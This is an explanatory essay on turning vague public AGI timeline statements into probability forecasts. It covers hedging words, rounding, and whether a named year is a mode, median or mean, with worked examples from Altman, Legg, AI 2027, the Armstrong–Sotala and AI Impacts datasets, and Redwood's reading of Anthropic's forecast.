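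Suppose that the speaker considers limits of five, ten and twenty years and names the shortest one by which they are at least 75% sure that AGI will have arrived. If they say "within a decade", then F(2036) is at least 75% and F(2031) is below 75%. The limits and the 75% are invented, but any similar rule gives the same kind of result. This inference rules out near-certainty by 2031 but barely constrains the median, which could be 2029 or 2035. Placing the median close to 2036 would require a further assumption.

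Doyle, Johnston and colleagues (2011), in *The Communication of Uncertain Scientific Advice During Natural Hazard Events*, tested how people spread a probability over such a period. They told scientists, emergency managers and others with related jobs that volcanologists gave a 68–88% chance of an explosive eruption "in the next 10 years" or "within the next 10 years". Participants then rated the likelihood of an eruption in particular years, on a seven-step scale from "extremely unlikely" to "virtually certain".

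| Wording | Year 10 rated likelier than year 1 | Rated equal | Year 10 rated less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In the next 10 years" | 23 people | 45 | 6 |
| "Within the next 10 years" | 16 people | 48 | 8 |

With "in", the tilt towards the end of the period was statistically significant. With "within", it was smaller and could be due to chance. For periods of less than a week, however, "within" does not remove the tilt. Doyle and colleagues call their result preliminary, and it comes from only one of the seven statements they tested.

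The ratings also may not be reliable as probabilities, because many participants seem to have applied the ten-year figure to each single year. If the chance of an eruption is the same every year, 68–88% over ten years means about 11–19% in the first year, which is "unlikely" on the scale that Doyle and colleagues used. Yet about 65% of the people who read "within" rated an eruption in the first year as "likely" or higher. So the experiment gives some support for a tilt towards the deadline, at least with "in", but it doesn't show how large the tilt should be. For AGI, a tilt might also be reasonable regardless of the experiment, because a forecaster can believe that the yearly chance will rise as the technology improves.

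A one-sided claim also leaves out the other end of the speaker's range. Someone who puts a chance between 50 and 70% can describe it as "more than 50%" or "less than 70%", as in the title of Hohle and Teigen's *More than 50% or Less than 70% Chance* (2018). *Framing of imprecise quantities* (Halberg and Teigen, 2009) examines when speakers prefer the lower limit to the upper one for uncertain amounts. Similarly, someone who expects AGI in five to fifteen years can say it is "at least five years away" or will come "within fifteen years". As with "possible" and "uncertain", a dataset could record these two statements as opposing views.

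### When "ten years" is a round number

A speaker who says "ten years" may be rounding from eight or twelve. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, found strong evidence of the same habit in the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey that asks people for the percent chance of future events. They infer how coarsely a person rounds from all of that person's answers to similar questions. If every answer is a multiple of ten, "40%" probably means between 35 and 45%. If some answers are 42% or 67%, the person seems to round more finely, so "40%" deserves a narrower interval.

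Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, examined answers to the same survey from 2002 to 2014. They found that individuals' rounding habits were fairly stable between waves, so a person's old answers may help interpret a new one. But about half of the respondents rounded less coarsely near 0 and 100% than in the middle of the scale, and rounding also varied with the topic. Giustinelli and colleagues therefore infer each person's rounding separately by topic and by part of the scale before replacing each answer with an interval.

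The method is easy to adapt to years, though no one in these studies was rounding them. In the table below, three invented speakers each say "ten years" at the end of 2026, and a converter knows some of the durations each gave in earlier forecasts.

| Earlier answers, in years | Likely rounding | "Ten years" means | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 12, 18, 20 | To the nearest year | 9.5–10.5 years | Mid-2036 to mid-2037 |
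| 5, 15, 20, 25 | To the nearest five | 7.5–12.5 years | Mid-2034 to mid-2039 |
| 10, 20, 30, 50 | To the nearest ten | 5–15 years | End of 2031 to end of 2041 |

The third speaker's "ten years" covers a whole decade of possible dates. But this pattern is only a guess, because someone who never rounds could happen to give four multiples of ten. Many public speakers have given only one or two durations, too few to show a pattern, so the widest interval is the cautious choice for them. The step size may also depend on how far away the date is, since "fifty years" could easily be rounded to the nearest ten, but "two years" is unlikely to be.

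Like the 60–85% range for "likely", the interval covers only uncertainty about which number the speaker had in mind. A converter should not use 2031 and 2041 as the 10th and 90th percentiles, because the third speaker might be almost sure of a date in 2035 or have a distribution that extends into the next century.

"Within a decade" sets a latest date but no earliest one, and the latest date may be rounded. Someone who says it in December 2026 may have chosen a decade as a convenient unit without thinking about the end of 2036 in particular. The phrase also sounds like "within the decade" or "this decade", which would mean by the end of 2029 or 2030. If a reporter changes "a" to "the", the limit becomes six or seven years earlier.

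### Altman's "few thousand days"

On 23 September 2024 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *The Intelligence Age*, a post on his personal blog, that "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)". He added that "it may take longer", but that he was confident "we'll get there". Superintelligence usually means AI that goes well beyond human ability.

Because the post has an exact date, the only unknown in the arithmetic is "a few".

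| "A few thousand" as | Date |
|---|---|
| 2,000 days | March 2030 |
| 3,000 days | December 2032 |
| 3,710 days, using the average for "a few" dents | November 2034 |
| 5,000 days | June 2038 |

A thousand days is about 2.7 years, and people can easily disagree about whether "a few" means two or five, so "a few thousand days" can mean anything from five and a half to nearly fourteen years. Few readers would guess that the range is so wide, and counting in days also makes the wait sound shorter.

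News reports simplified Altman's claim. The news site OODA Loop wrote that he had suggested superintelligence "could emerge within the next decade", before quoting him in full. A decade from the post ends in September 2034, after about 3,650 days, so this paraphrase excludes four or five thousand days. The headline of Morris (2024), *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, adds "just" and omits the warning that it may take longer.

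The probability is as uncertain as the date. Readings of "could" range from 5% to 60%, and "possible" is at least as vague. If coders combine the extremes of date and probability, one could defensibly record Altman's sentence as a 60% chance by March 2030 and another as a 5% chance by June 2038. The first implies a median before March 2030, and the second implies a median after June 2038, perhaps by decades.

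The rest of the sentence helps a little. "It may take longer" means Altman isn't certain it will happen by the end of the period. Because it comes straight after "possible", it also suggests that a few thousand days is towards the early end of what he expects, as does the exclamation mark. "Confident we'll get there" limits the probability of never, but not to a specific number, and doesn't indicate when.

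A cautious coder could reduce all this to "F(June 2038) is at least 5%", where F is the probability that superintelligence has arrived by a given date. Using the latest date makes the lower limit safer, because F cannot fall over time. The same lower limit holds for AGI, provided that any superintelligent system would also count as AGI. An upper limit for superintelligence would not apply to AGI, because AGI could arrive years earlier.

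The count also has to start from the date of the post. About 740 days had passed by the start of October 2026, so someone who quoted the phrase then as a new forecast would move every date in the table two years later.

Altman's later remarks do not settle the matter. In a November 2024 interview, he told Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, "We basically know what to go do" to reach AGI. That remark shows confidence about the method but gives no date. In 2025 he called AGI "not a super-useful term", which makes it harder to tell which event any later date would refer to.

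## When someone names a single year, what does the year stand for?

A single year is even less informative than "likely" or "within a decade" to someone estimating a distribution, because it contains no hint of a probability. Someone who says "AGI in 2034" may mean the most likely year, the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, or the earliest year worth preparing for. If the distribution is skewed, these can be many years apart.

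### Six dates from one forecaster

The example forecaster in the first section gives AGI an 80% chance of ever arriving, with 2034 as the single most likely year. Four of the dates below follow directly from that forecaster's figures. The earliest plausible date and the mean are estimates made by spreading the probability evenly between one figure and the next.

| What the year stands for | Date | Chance of arrival by then |
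|---|---|---|
| Earliest plausible date, taken here as a 5% chance | End of 2028 | 5% |
| Planning date, for someone who wants to be ready in nine cases out of ten | End of 2030 | 10% |
| Mode | 2034 | 28% |
| Median, given that AGI arrives | End of 2037 | 40% |
| Median | End of 2040 | 50% |
| Mean, given that AGI arrives | Mid-2043 | 53% |

Each of these is an honest answer to "When will AGI arrive?", and the earliest and latest are almost fifteen years apart. The mode, median and mean fall in the order typical of a right-skewed distribution, which has a long tail of late dates. Most curves for AGI's arrival are right-skewed because it can't arrive before today but could arrive a century from now. A converter who records "2034" as a median would put F(2034) at 50% instead of 28%.

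Two other kinds of date, company targets and the dates in stories, have no fixed place on the curve. Armstrong and Sotala point out in their classification of AI predictions that a plan is a conditional claim that someone who carries it out will succeed. "Our roadmap has AGI in 2029" therefore gives information about F(2029) only if the company follows the roadmap. A story about AGI needs a year in which it arrives, and the writer may pick the most likely year or one close enough to hold the reader's attention.

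### Why the question has to define the answer

Gneiting (2009) argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that a request for a single number makes sense only if the person asking either names the summary they want, such as the median, or announces in advance how they will score the answer. A forecaster who knows the scoring method can work out which date to give.

Suppose the penalty is one point for every year between the named date and AGI's actual arrival. Naming a date one year later adds a point if AGI has already arrived (probability F) and removes a point if it hasn't. The forecaster should keep moving the date later until the two chances are equal, which happens at the median. If the penalty is instead nine points for each year AGI arrives before the named date, and still one point for each year it arrives after, the forecaster should stop much sooner, where 9 · F = 1 − F,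 or F = 10%. This is the planning date in the table, and it suits a government that would much rather prepare too early than too late.

If the penalty is the square of the error, the best answer is the mean. A twenty-year miss carries 400 times the penalty of a one-year miss, so the late tail has far more influence. Anyone who gives "never" some probability has no best answer under this rule, because they would always do better by naming a later date.

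A prize for naming the exact calendar year would make the mode the best answer. This works only because calendar years are discrete. For a continuous distribution, *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) lists the mode among the summaries that no scoring rule can reliably elicit from an honest forecaster, though scoring rules can generally elicit means and percentiles.

Gneiting uses a simulation to show the problem with asking for "a forecast" and choosing the score afterwards. Three imaginary forecasters predict the next day's value of a volatile asset, 100,000 times. The "statistician" knows the process that generates the values and always gives the true mean. The "optimist" always says 5 and the "pessimist" always says 0.05. On squared error, the statistician wins easily. On absolute error, the pessimist narrowly wins, averaging 0.96 against 0.97. On a score that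 divides the error by the forecast, the optimist wins.

The statistician knew more than the other two but gave the mean, which doesn't minimize expected absolute error. A fourth forecaster, who has the same knowledge but is told beforehand how forecasts will be scored, gives the median instead. For this asset, the median is a little under half the mean, and giving it lowers the average absolute error to 0.86.

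An executive who names a year for AGI on a conference stage hasn't been told how the forecast will be scored. The speaker may care about being caught out by an early arrival, looking foolish when the year passes, or impressing investors, and each of these favours a different date. In weather or economics, a long record of forecasts and outcomes can help reveal a forecaster's habit, but AGI will arrive at most once, so no one can build up such a record for it.

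The same ambiguity affects averages. Suppose two people share the example forecaster's beliefs exactly, but one reports the mode, 2034, and the other the median, 2040. Their answers average 2037, which is neither, and the six-year gap looks like a disagreement. Two other people might both say 2034, one meaning the mode and the other the median, and appear to agree when they don't.

Averages of point predictions tend to be more accurate than the individual predictions, and *Interpreting Point Predictions* (Manski, 2016) explains that this has an algebraic basis. If AGI arrived in 2036, predictions of 2034 and 2040 would be off by two and four years, or three on average, but their average, 2037, would be off by only one. If it arrived in 2045, the predictions would be off by eleven and five years, and their average by eight, which equals the mean of their errors. The error of the average date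 can never exceed the mean of the individual errors, whatever each person meant by their year, so the average's accuracy is not evidence that everyone was answering the same question.

### What people report when nobody defines the question

The US Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists for both a single number and a set of probabilities. *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) examines how the two relate for GDP growth and inflation. Most of the single numbers were quite close to the centre of the forecaster's own distribution. When they differed, the single number tended to give a more favourable view of the economy than the distribution's mean, median or mode.

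This offers only limited reassurance about AGI dates. Suppose an economist gives inflation a 25% chance of being between 1 and 2%, a 50% chance of 2 to 3%, and a 25% chance of 3 to 4%. The mean and median are both 2.5%, which is also the natural figure for the mode. A prediction of 2.5% would be close to the centre on any definition, so it wouldn't show which one the economist uses. The example forecaster's mode and conditional mean for AGI are about nine years apart, so knowing that the forecaster's named year is "close to the centre" does very little to show which year they mean.

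The tilt towards good news may carry over to AGI dates, but its direction would depend on the speaker. Someone selling AI products might give an earlier date, and someone who dreads AGI a later one. This is a guess, because the economists were all forecasting an economy that most people would like to see grow.

Software projects are a closer parallel because the work they require is also right-skewed, meaning a project can overrun its estimate by much more than it can come in under it. Jørgensen's *Communication of software cost estimates* reports two studies of what people in the industry mean by an "effort estimate".

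For one study, Jørgensen paid 42 companies, mainly from Russia, Ukraine, Romania and India, to estimate the effort needed for a simple web application and a complex inventory system. The companies knew they wouldn't have to build either system, which removed the temptation to bid low. They then gave the probability that the actual effort would fall into each of seven ranges, from less than half the estimate to more than twice as much. Adding up the probabilities for the ranges above the estimate gives the chance, in the company's own judgment, of exceeding it. Jørgensen classed an estimate as "ideal effort" if that chance was above 80%, and as the median if it was around 50%.

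In the other study, 423 developers from fourteen companies estimated four tasks and then chose the description closest to what they had meant by their estimates. "Ideal effort" here covers the answers "almost no problems" and "no major problems".

| Meaning of the estimate | Chance of staying within it (company study) | Companies, complex system | Companies, simple system | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
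| Ideal effort | Under 20% | 36% | 28% | 37% |
| Most likely effort | 20–39% | 23% | 27% | 27% |
| Median effort | 40–59% | 28% | 24% | 5% |
| Risk-averse effort | 60% or more | 13% | 21% | 9% |
| Unknown or other | – | Not a category | Not a category | 22% |

Only one developer in twenty had meant the median. Almost two thirds had meant either the ideal or the most likely effort, both of which usually lie below the median when overruns have a long tail. The companies look more balanced, but their labels depend on Jørgensen's cut-offs. He also suggests that people think more idealistically about their own work than about a team project. Some developers may have had no particular meaning in mind until they saw the list, which would make their estimates even harder to interpret.

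Even developers at the same company meant different things by their estimates. Of the 166 developers at one company, 35% meant ideal effort, 31% the most likely effort and 6% the median. Only seven of the 42 companies described their estimates clearly enough to show which kind they had given. Among the developers, 43% said they always tell others what they mean, though Jørgensen warns that some may have given the answer they thought was correct.

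An executive who says when their own company will build AGI is somewhat like the developers. "2029" might be the date if no major problem comes up, in which case F(2029) would be below 20% by the cut-offs in the company study. An outside forecaster, who has no schedule to defend, may be more like the economists. Both comparisons are loose, because software developers have usually completed many similar tasks and nobody has ever built an AGI.

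Without further information, a cautious coder could record only that F at the named year is between about 5 and 60%. Many will prefer to treat the year as a median, which conveniently gives the curve a point to pass through. But if the speaker meant the mode, the ideal case or the earliest plausible date, their median is probably later than the year they named, so the converted forecast will be too early. The forecast could also be too late if the speaker meant the mean or a cautious late date, but those meanings were much rarer, at least among the software developers.

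### "A two-year timeline"

People who follow AGI forecasts closely have the same difficulty. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a post on the forum LessWrong from April 2026, is about the casual remark "I have a two-year AGI timeline". Its author first thought the two years must be a mean. But the ordinary mean is infinite or undefined if AGI might never arrive, so the remaining options are the mean given that AGI arrives, the median, or some other percentile. The author guessed that most people mean the median, because the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, the research group Epoch AI and the survey of AI researchers known as ESPAI all use it.

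One reader replied that they usually think of the mode, and that this makes timelines look shorter. The example forecaster, speaking in December 2026, would have a timeline of seven or eight years by the mode and fourteen by the median. A single reply can't show how common it is to mean the mode. The author's guess isn't strong evidence either, since organisations that publish forecasts have to define their measure and people in conversation don't.

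### The year in *AI 2027*

The clearest case of people mistaking a mode for a median is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within about a year, in 2027.

The year in *AI 2027* began close to a median forecast, but by publication it was roughly a mode and partly just the date of a story. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview of August 2026, Lifland says the timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in early 2024. By publication, that median had moved later. The team kept 2027 because they still saw it as one of the most likely years, or close to the mode, and because shifting the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

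Lifland also explains why a good scenario can't simply follow the most likely path. If some kind of extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include one, yet the chance of two years passing without one is only 48%. So even when the scenario's year is a mode, the events around it may not be the most likely ones.

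In January 2026, after the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, several newspapers reported that its forecasters had pushed back their AGI forecast. *The Guardian*'s headline began "Leading AI expert delays timeline". The organisation responded with a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It objects that some of the articles implied the forecasters had once been confident AGI would arrive in 2027, which they never were, and it lists two mistakes in how the articles compared the old and new dates.

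*The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* wrongly compared two different summaries, the old mode and the new model's prediction with "median parameters". *The Washington Post* also compared the old mode with new medians that Kokotajlo had posted. All four papers mistakenly presented the results shown by default on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, when they were based on Lifland's settings.

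A single year can also be the result of running a model with "median parameters", which means setting every input to its median. This result can differ from the median of all the results the model produces. Suppose AGI requires two stages of research, one after the other, and each independently takes one, two or nine years with equal probability. The median for each stage is two years, so the model with median parameters gives four. But only four of the nine equally likely combinations take four years or less, and the median total is ten years.

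Finding the real change of view requires comparing medians with medians. The table does this for AGI. In the table, a bare year means the middle of that year, as it does in AI Futures Project's own graph.

| | Median in April 2025 | Median in January 2026 | Real change | Apparent change from the scenario's 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years | About 3.5 years |
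| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years | About 7.5 years |

The forecasts had moved later, as the newspapers reported, but switching between summaries accounts for about one year of Kokotajlo's apparent delay and four years of Lifland's, more than half of Lifland's total. Then attributing Lifland's date to Kokotajlo would have turned a change of two and a half years into one of seven and a half.

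Comparing modes gives an even smaller change. In the distribution Ord describes, Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, about a year later than the scenario's. On a skewed curve, moving probability from the near future into the tail can shift the median much more than the peak. AI Futures Project concedes that the comparison was hard for reporters to get right, because it had not given its old medians or its new mode much prominence.

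### Shane Legg's 2025 and 2028

For a decade, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave 2025 as his date for roughly human-level AGI. When he tried to quantify his beliefs more systematically in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he found that 2025 was his mode and 2028 was his mean. He wrote that he hadn't become more pessimistic. The probability he gave to the years between 2030 and 2040 pulled the mean later. Someone who compared the old 2025 with the new 2028 would wrongly conclude that his forecast had moved three years later.

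On 31 December 2011, Legg left his prediction unchanged and described it as a lognormal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming that nothing like a nuclear war intervened. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the waiting time has a long right tail. The mean and the mode determine the rest of the distribution.

1. Count from the start of 2012, and read each year as the start of that year. The mean wait is then 16 years and its mode is 13.
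2. Find the spread, σ, which is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the wait. For a lognormal, ln(mean/mode) = 1.5σ², and ln(16/13) is 0.208, so σ is about 0.37.
3. The median is the mean multiplied by exp(−σ²/2), which gives 14.9 years, or December 2026.
4. For the 10th and 90th percentiles, divide and multiply the median by exp(1.28σ), or 1.61. The results are 9.3 and 24.1 years, which correspond to the spring of 2021 and January 2036.

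So Legg's mode of 2025 and mean of 2028 imply a median close to 2027, with an 80% chance that AGI arrives between 2021 and 2036. Counting from the start of 2010 instead changes each of these dates by less than six months. Rounding matters more. If the mode and mean could each be off by half a year, the median stays between about mid-2026 and mid-2027, but the 90th percentile could be anywhere from late 2033 to early 2038.

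His other statements only partly fit this curve. In a 2011 interview, he gave 2018, 2028 and 2050 as the years by which human-level machine intelligence had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The middle year is close to the lognormal's median, but the range is 32 years wide instead of 15. He gave a 10% chance by 2018, while the lognormal gives about 2% by the end of that year. Someone who had only one of the two statements would have no reason to expect that the other implies a different distribution.

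Even Legg's explicit range needs interpretation. In the 2009 post, he gave a "90% credibility region" of 2018 to 2036, which most readers would take to be his 5th and 95th percentiles. A lognormal with his mean and mode, counted from the start of 2010, puts those percentiles in mid-2019 and early 2040. The shortest interval containing 90% of the same distribution matches his range much better, running from early 2018 to mid-2037. If he meant this kind of region, he gave about a 2% chance to earlier dates and an 8% chance to later ones, not 5% to each.

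The year 2028 has also come to stand for a different event. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg now gives even odds that, by that year, an agent will be able to handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, covering the whole range of human cognition, three to six years after that. A dataset that recorded only the year would show Legg repeating the same forecast since 2009, even though 2028 was first a mean, then a median as well, and is now the median for something he distinguishes from full AGI.

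AGIRecord, a website that tracks AGI predictions, lists a different year, 2018, as the predicted arrival in Legg's 2011 forecast. It marks the forecast as incorrect because 2018 passed without human-level AI. But in the interview the site cites, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, which means he gave a 90% chance that it would not arrive by then.

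## How have collections of public AGI predictions turned statements into numbers?

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reduced 95 public predictions of human-level AI to one date each. The research group AI Impacts later cleaned up their dataset and coded it under a different rule, which gave a typical date three to seven years later than the original. The predictions go back to the 1950s, so neither result is a very good guide to when AGI will arrive. But because the two groups coded largely the same statements, comparing their results helps show how much the coding rule matters.

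### One date per statement

Two researchers had searched the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and collected 257 predictions about AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used the 95 that included a timeline. Armstrong went through these and chose one year for each, which he called a "median human-level AI estimate". He followed these rules:

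- For a range, take the midpoint, rounded down.
- For a year with a 50% probability, take that year.
- For a collection of expert opinions, take the median expert's date.
- For a date that refers only to a lesser or greater AI, such as partial AI or superintelligence, take the date unchanged.
- For an ambiguous phrase such as "within thirty years" or "during this century", read the surrounding text and decide whether it is a range or an end date.

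The last rule depends heavily on the coder's judgment. If someone said "within thirty years" in 1990, Armstrong records 2005 when he reads the phrase as a range and 2020 when he reads it as an end date.

He justified not adjusting the dates for lesser and greater AI by noting that the list had few of either, in about equal numbers. If the errors are similar in size, they may roughly cancel in an average, but individual entries will still be wrong. For example, if someone expects AGI in 2030 and superintelligence in 2040 but gives only the superintelligence date, their entry is ten years too late.

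The label "median" is also more specific than most of the statements, because Armstrong's rule applies it to every bare year, whatever the speaker meant.

The median of the 95 dates was 2030 and the mean was 2040. One entry is Armstrong's own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207. He kept it in the analysis as a non-expert prediction, although he no longer stood by it. That entry raises the mean by almost two years and barely affects the median.

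### Two limits per statement

AI Impacts first removed duplicates, summaries of large surveys, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that did not seem to be about general AI. It also dropped some data that looked biased and added a few missing predictions. This left 65 predictions, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*.

The group then recorded up to two dates from each statement. The "minimum probable year" is the earliest year by which the statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not. The "maximum improbable year" is the latest year by which it implies that human-level AI is less likely than not. The first is an upper limit on the median of the speaker's F(t), and the second is a lower limit. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both, which sets the median at 2045. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the lower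 limit, 2080.

The table applies both rules to the five invented claims from the first section, with "a few" taken as four years. Some of the entries are judgement calls.

| Invented claim, December 2026 | Armstrong's single date | AI Impacts: more likely than not by | AI Impacts: less likely than not by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "AGI within a few years." | 2028 or 2030 | 2030 | None |
| B: "My median is 2032." | 2032 | 2032 | 2032 |
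| C: "It could arrive as early as 2028." | 2028 | None | 2028, if "could" means less than an even chance |
| D: "10% by the end of 2030, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075." | 2040 | 2040 | 2040 |
| E: "I don't expect it before 2040." | 2040 | None | 2039 |

The rules agree on B and D, where the speaker gives a median. They differ most on C and E. Armstrong's rule requires a date from every statement, whereas AI Impacts can leave a cell empty. Armstrong's rule therefore gives E a median of 2040, even if the speaker thinks AGI is impossible.

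The results for the real statements were as follows.

| | Armstrong's dates, original 95 | Armstrong's dates, cleaned set | AI Impacts: more likely than not by | AI Impacts: less likely than not by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2030 | 2030 | 2037 | 2033 |
| Mean | 2040 | 2046 | 2067 | 2067 |

Cleaning the data left the median at 2030, so most of the move to 2033 and 2037 seems to come from the coding. The comparison is inexact because each of the last two columns covers only the statements that gave that kind of limit. AI Impacts calls its own means "fairly meaningless" because a few extreme dates dominate them.

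AI Impacts also gives an example of each rule misleading. One person says that AI will come "in about 100 years" and another says "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same thing, but if Armstrong treats "within" as a range, the second person's date is 50 years away and the two appear to disagree by 50 years. AI Impacts' rule gives both people the same upper limit of 100 years. It does worse with someone who says that AI will "obviously exist before 3000AD", which it records as "more likely than not by 3000". That is true but easy to mistake for a forecast that AI will arrive in 3000.

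The same problem arises whenever someone else chooses the date. If a person who thinks AI is more likely than not by 2020 is asked whether it will exist by 2060, they will say yes, and the dataset will record their prediction as 2060. The median of 2037 is therefore probably later than what those speakers believed.

AI Impacts also compared the coded statements with seven surveys of roughly similar people. Three surveys had medians 7, 11 and 23 years later than the statements, three fell within the statements' range, and one was two years earlier. AI Impacts puts the typical difference at around a decade and suspects that people with exciting views are more likely to volunteer them, which is one reason a tally of public statements is not a forecast. Its coding tends to make the predicted dates look later than they were, so the real difference may be larger.

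### The spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that predictions by experts looked just like those by non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a misread column in their spreadsheet.

Eight columns in the public dataset recorded how each person had arrived at their date, including "causal model", "outside view", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". "Expert authority" seems to have covered experts who relied on their own intuition and non-experts who relied on expert opinion, so it would include a journalist who deferred to AI researchers but not an AI researcher who gave an argument. The dataset had no column for whether a person was an expert.

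The mistake is evident from the counts. The label applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, which are exactly the numbers of expert and non-expert predictions the paper reports. Five people who appeared in the dataset more than once, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was based on an error.

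The error undermines every comparison between experts and non-experts in the paper, including the finding that both groups often predicted AI in 16 to 25 years (21 of the 62 supposed experts and 13 of the 33 supposed non-experts did so). The error doesn't affect the 95 dates, their median, or the test of whether people predict that AI will arrive at the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala found little evidence that they do.

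AI Impacts sorted people by field and found that, among predictions since 2000, the median "more likely than not" year was 2033 for 13 researchers working specifically on AGI and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers. In Armstrong's new chart of the same groups, 54% of the AGI researchers' predictions and 27% of the other AI researchers' fell 10 to 25 years ahead. He called the data "incredibly sparse", and with groups this small, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

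### A list from 2025

People still collect AGI predictions, though often for a different purpose. Each year the LessWrong user jessicata publishes a list of recent predictions about AI and checks the ones that have come due. She describes *2025 in AI predictions* as a convenience sample. It groups the quotes by year and keeps the speakers' own words, which let readers check the coding.

The years in this list can't be used as medians, because when a speaker gives a range, jessicata usually seems to file the quote under the last year of the range. The table compares this with Armstrong's midpoint rule, counting from 2025.

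| Speaker and event | Range | Year in the list | Armstrong's midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liron, on runaway self-improvement by an AI | 1–15 years | 2040 | 2033 |
| Ilya Sutskever, on AI that learns as well as a human | 5–20 years | 2045 | 2037 |
| Steven Byrnes, on the next paradigm in AI | 5–25 years | 2050 | 2040 |

The far end of a range is a sensible choice for checking predictions, because a claim of "five to twenty years" hasn't failed until the twenty years are up. But copying these years into a dataset of medians would make the speakers look seven to ten years more sceptical than the midpoint rule does.

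The probabilities vary too. The list's 2028 entries include Legg's 50% chance of AGI and a 75% chance from the researcher Andrew Critch, who uses his own definition. Its 2035 entries include Ege Erdil's estimate of about a 30% chance that remote work will be fully automated within ten years.

A reader caught one outright mistake. jessicata had assigned the year 2035 to a prediction by the research organisation Forethought about a century of technological progress in a decade. She had counted the decade from the date of publication, but the reader pointed out that it starts when transformative AI arrives, whenever that is. She replaced the entry.

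Readers also disagreed over how to mark a prediction whose deadline had passed. In 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. jessicata marked this "False in the relevant sense" and rejected line count as a measure because a simple script can produce any number of lines. A reader replied that lines of code might be exactly what Amodei had meant. jessicata also writes that "AGI" is becoming a less useful term and that predictions need more precise definitions.

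### What did Anthropic predict?

*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a late 2025 post from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, tries to supply such a definition in detail. Redwood wanted to turn Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" into one that could prove clearly wrong.

The first difficulty is that Anthropic and Amodei had worded the forecast in several ways.

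| Where | Wording |
|---|---|
| Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* | It "could come as early as 2026", or take much longer |
| Anthropic's submission to the White House, March 2025 | It "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
| The same submission | It "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029 |
| Anthropic's blog post about the submission | "We expect" it in "late 2026 or early 2027" |

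The blog post attributes its version of the claim to Amodei's essay, but the essay's wording is much weaker. Redwood thinks "we expect" suggests a probability above 50%, "could" suggests perhaps more than 25%, and the sentence about the Administration suggests maybe 80% by January 2029. Redwood settles on about 50% by early 2027. A coder who had seen only the essay's "could" would have had no good reason to choose 50%.

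Redwood then defines the event. Besides being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, Amodei's powerful AI can work alone for days or weeks and run in millions of copies. From this description Redwood infers three abilities that can be checked:

1. The AI can do virtually all AI research and development without human help, at least as fast as people would.
2. It can do virtually all the remote scientific research at any given company or laboratory, in most fields.
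3. It can do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

Finally, Redwood sets a deadline by reading "early 2027" as the first third of the year and, to be charitable, extending it to the first half. It counts the prediction as false if AI systems clearly have none of these abilities at the start of July 2027. Redwood's own probability for powerful AI by early 2027 was about 6%.

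Redwood inferred all three abilities, and Anthropic might not accept them. A commenter on jessicata's list read the same statement as requiring only that the AI complete tasks a Nobel Prize winner could finish in hours, days or perhaps weeks, whereas discoveries that win the prize take years. This reading requires less of the AI, so someone could consistently give it a much higher probability than Redwood's version.

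Redwood also built a timeline leading to powerful AI in March 2027, so that people could check progress before the deadline. To do this, it compressed the sequence of events in *AI 2027* to about 60% of its original length. In this timeline, AI makes research engineers almost three times as productive by June 2026 and about five times as productive by September. These milestones may help test the forecast, but a dataset should not list them as Anthropic's predictions.

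### How the event changes the forecast

Redwood's post shows how much a forecast depends on the event chosen, even when one person makes all the forecasts. The author gives figures for how he would update his forecasts of two events if progress up to June 2026 matched the fast timeline.

| Event | Chance by early 2027 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research and development | 20% | Around mid-2029 |
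| Powerful AI | 15% | Start of 2031 |

Both rows have the same forecaster and evidence, but their medians are about a year and a half apart. If two speakers each gave one of these medians, a dataset labelled "AGI" would appear to show a disagreement that might not exist.

Sometimes logic can connect forecasts for different events. Suppose that the harder event H cannot happen unless the easier event E has already happened. Then for every date t,

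F_H(t) ≤ F_E(t)

For example, H could be powerful AI and E the automation of AI research. A forecast for one limits the forecast for the other but doesn't determine it. If the median for E is mid-2029, H has at most a 50% chance by then, so the median for H is mid-2029 or later. If the median for H is 2031, E has at least a 50% chance by 2031.

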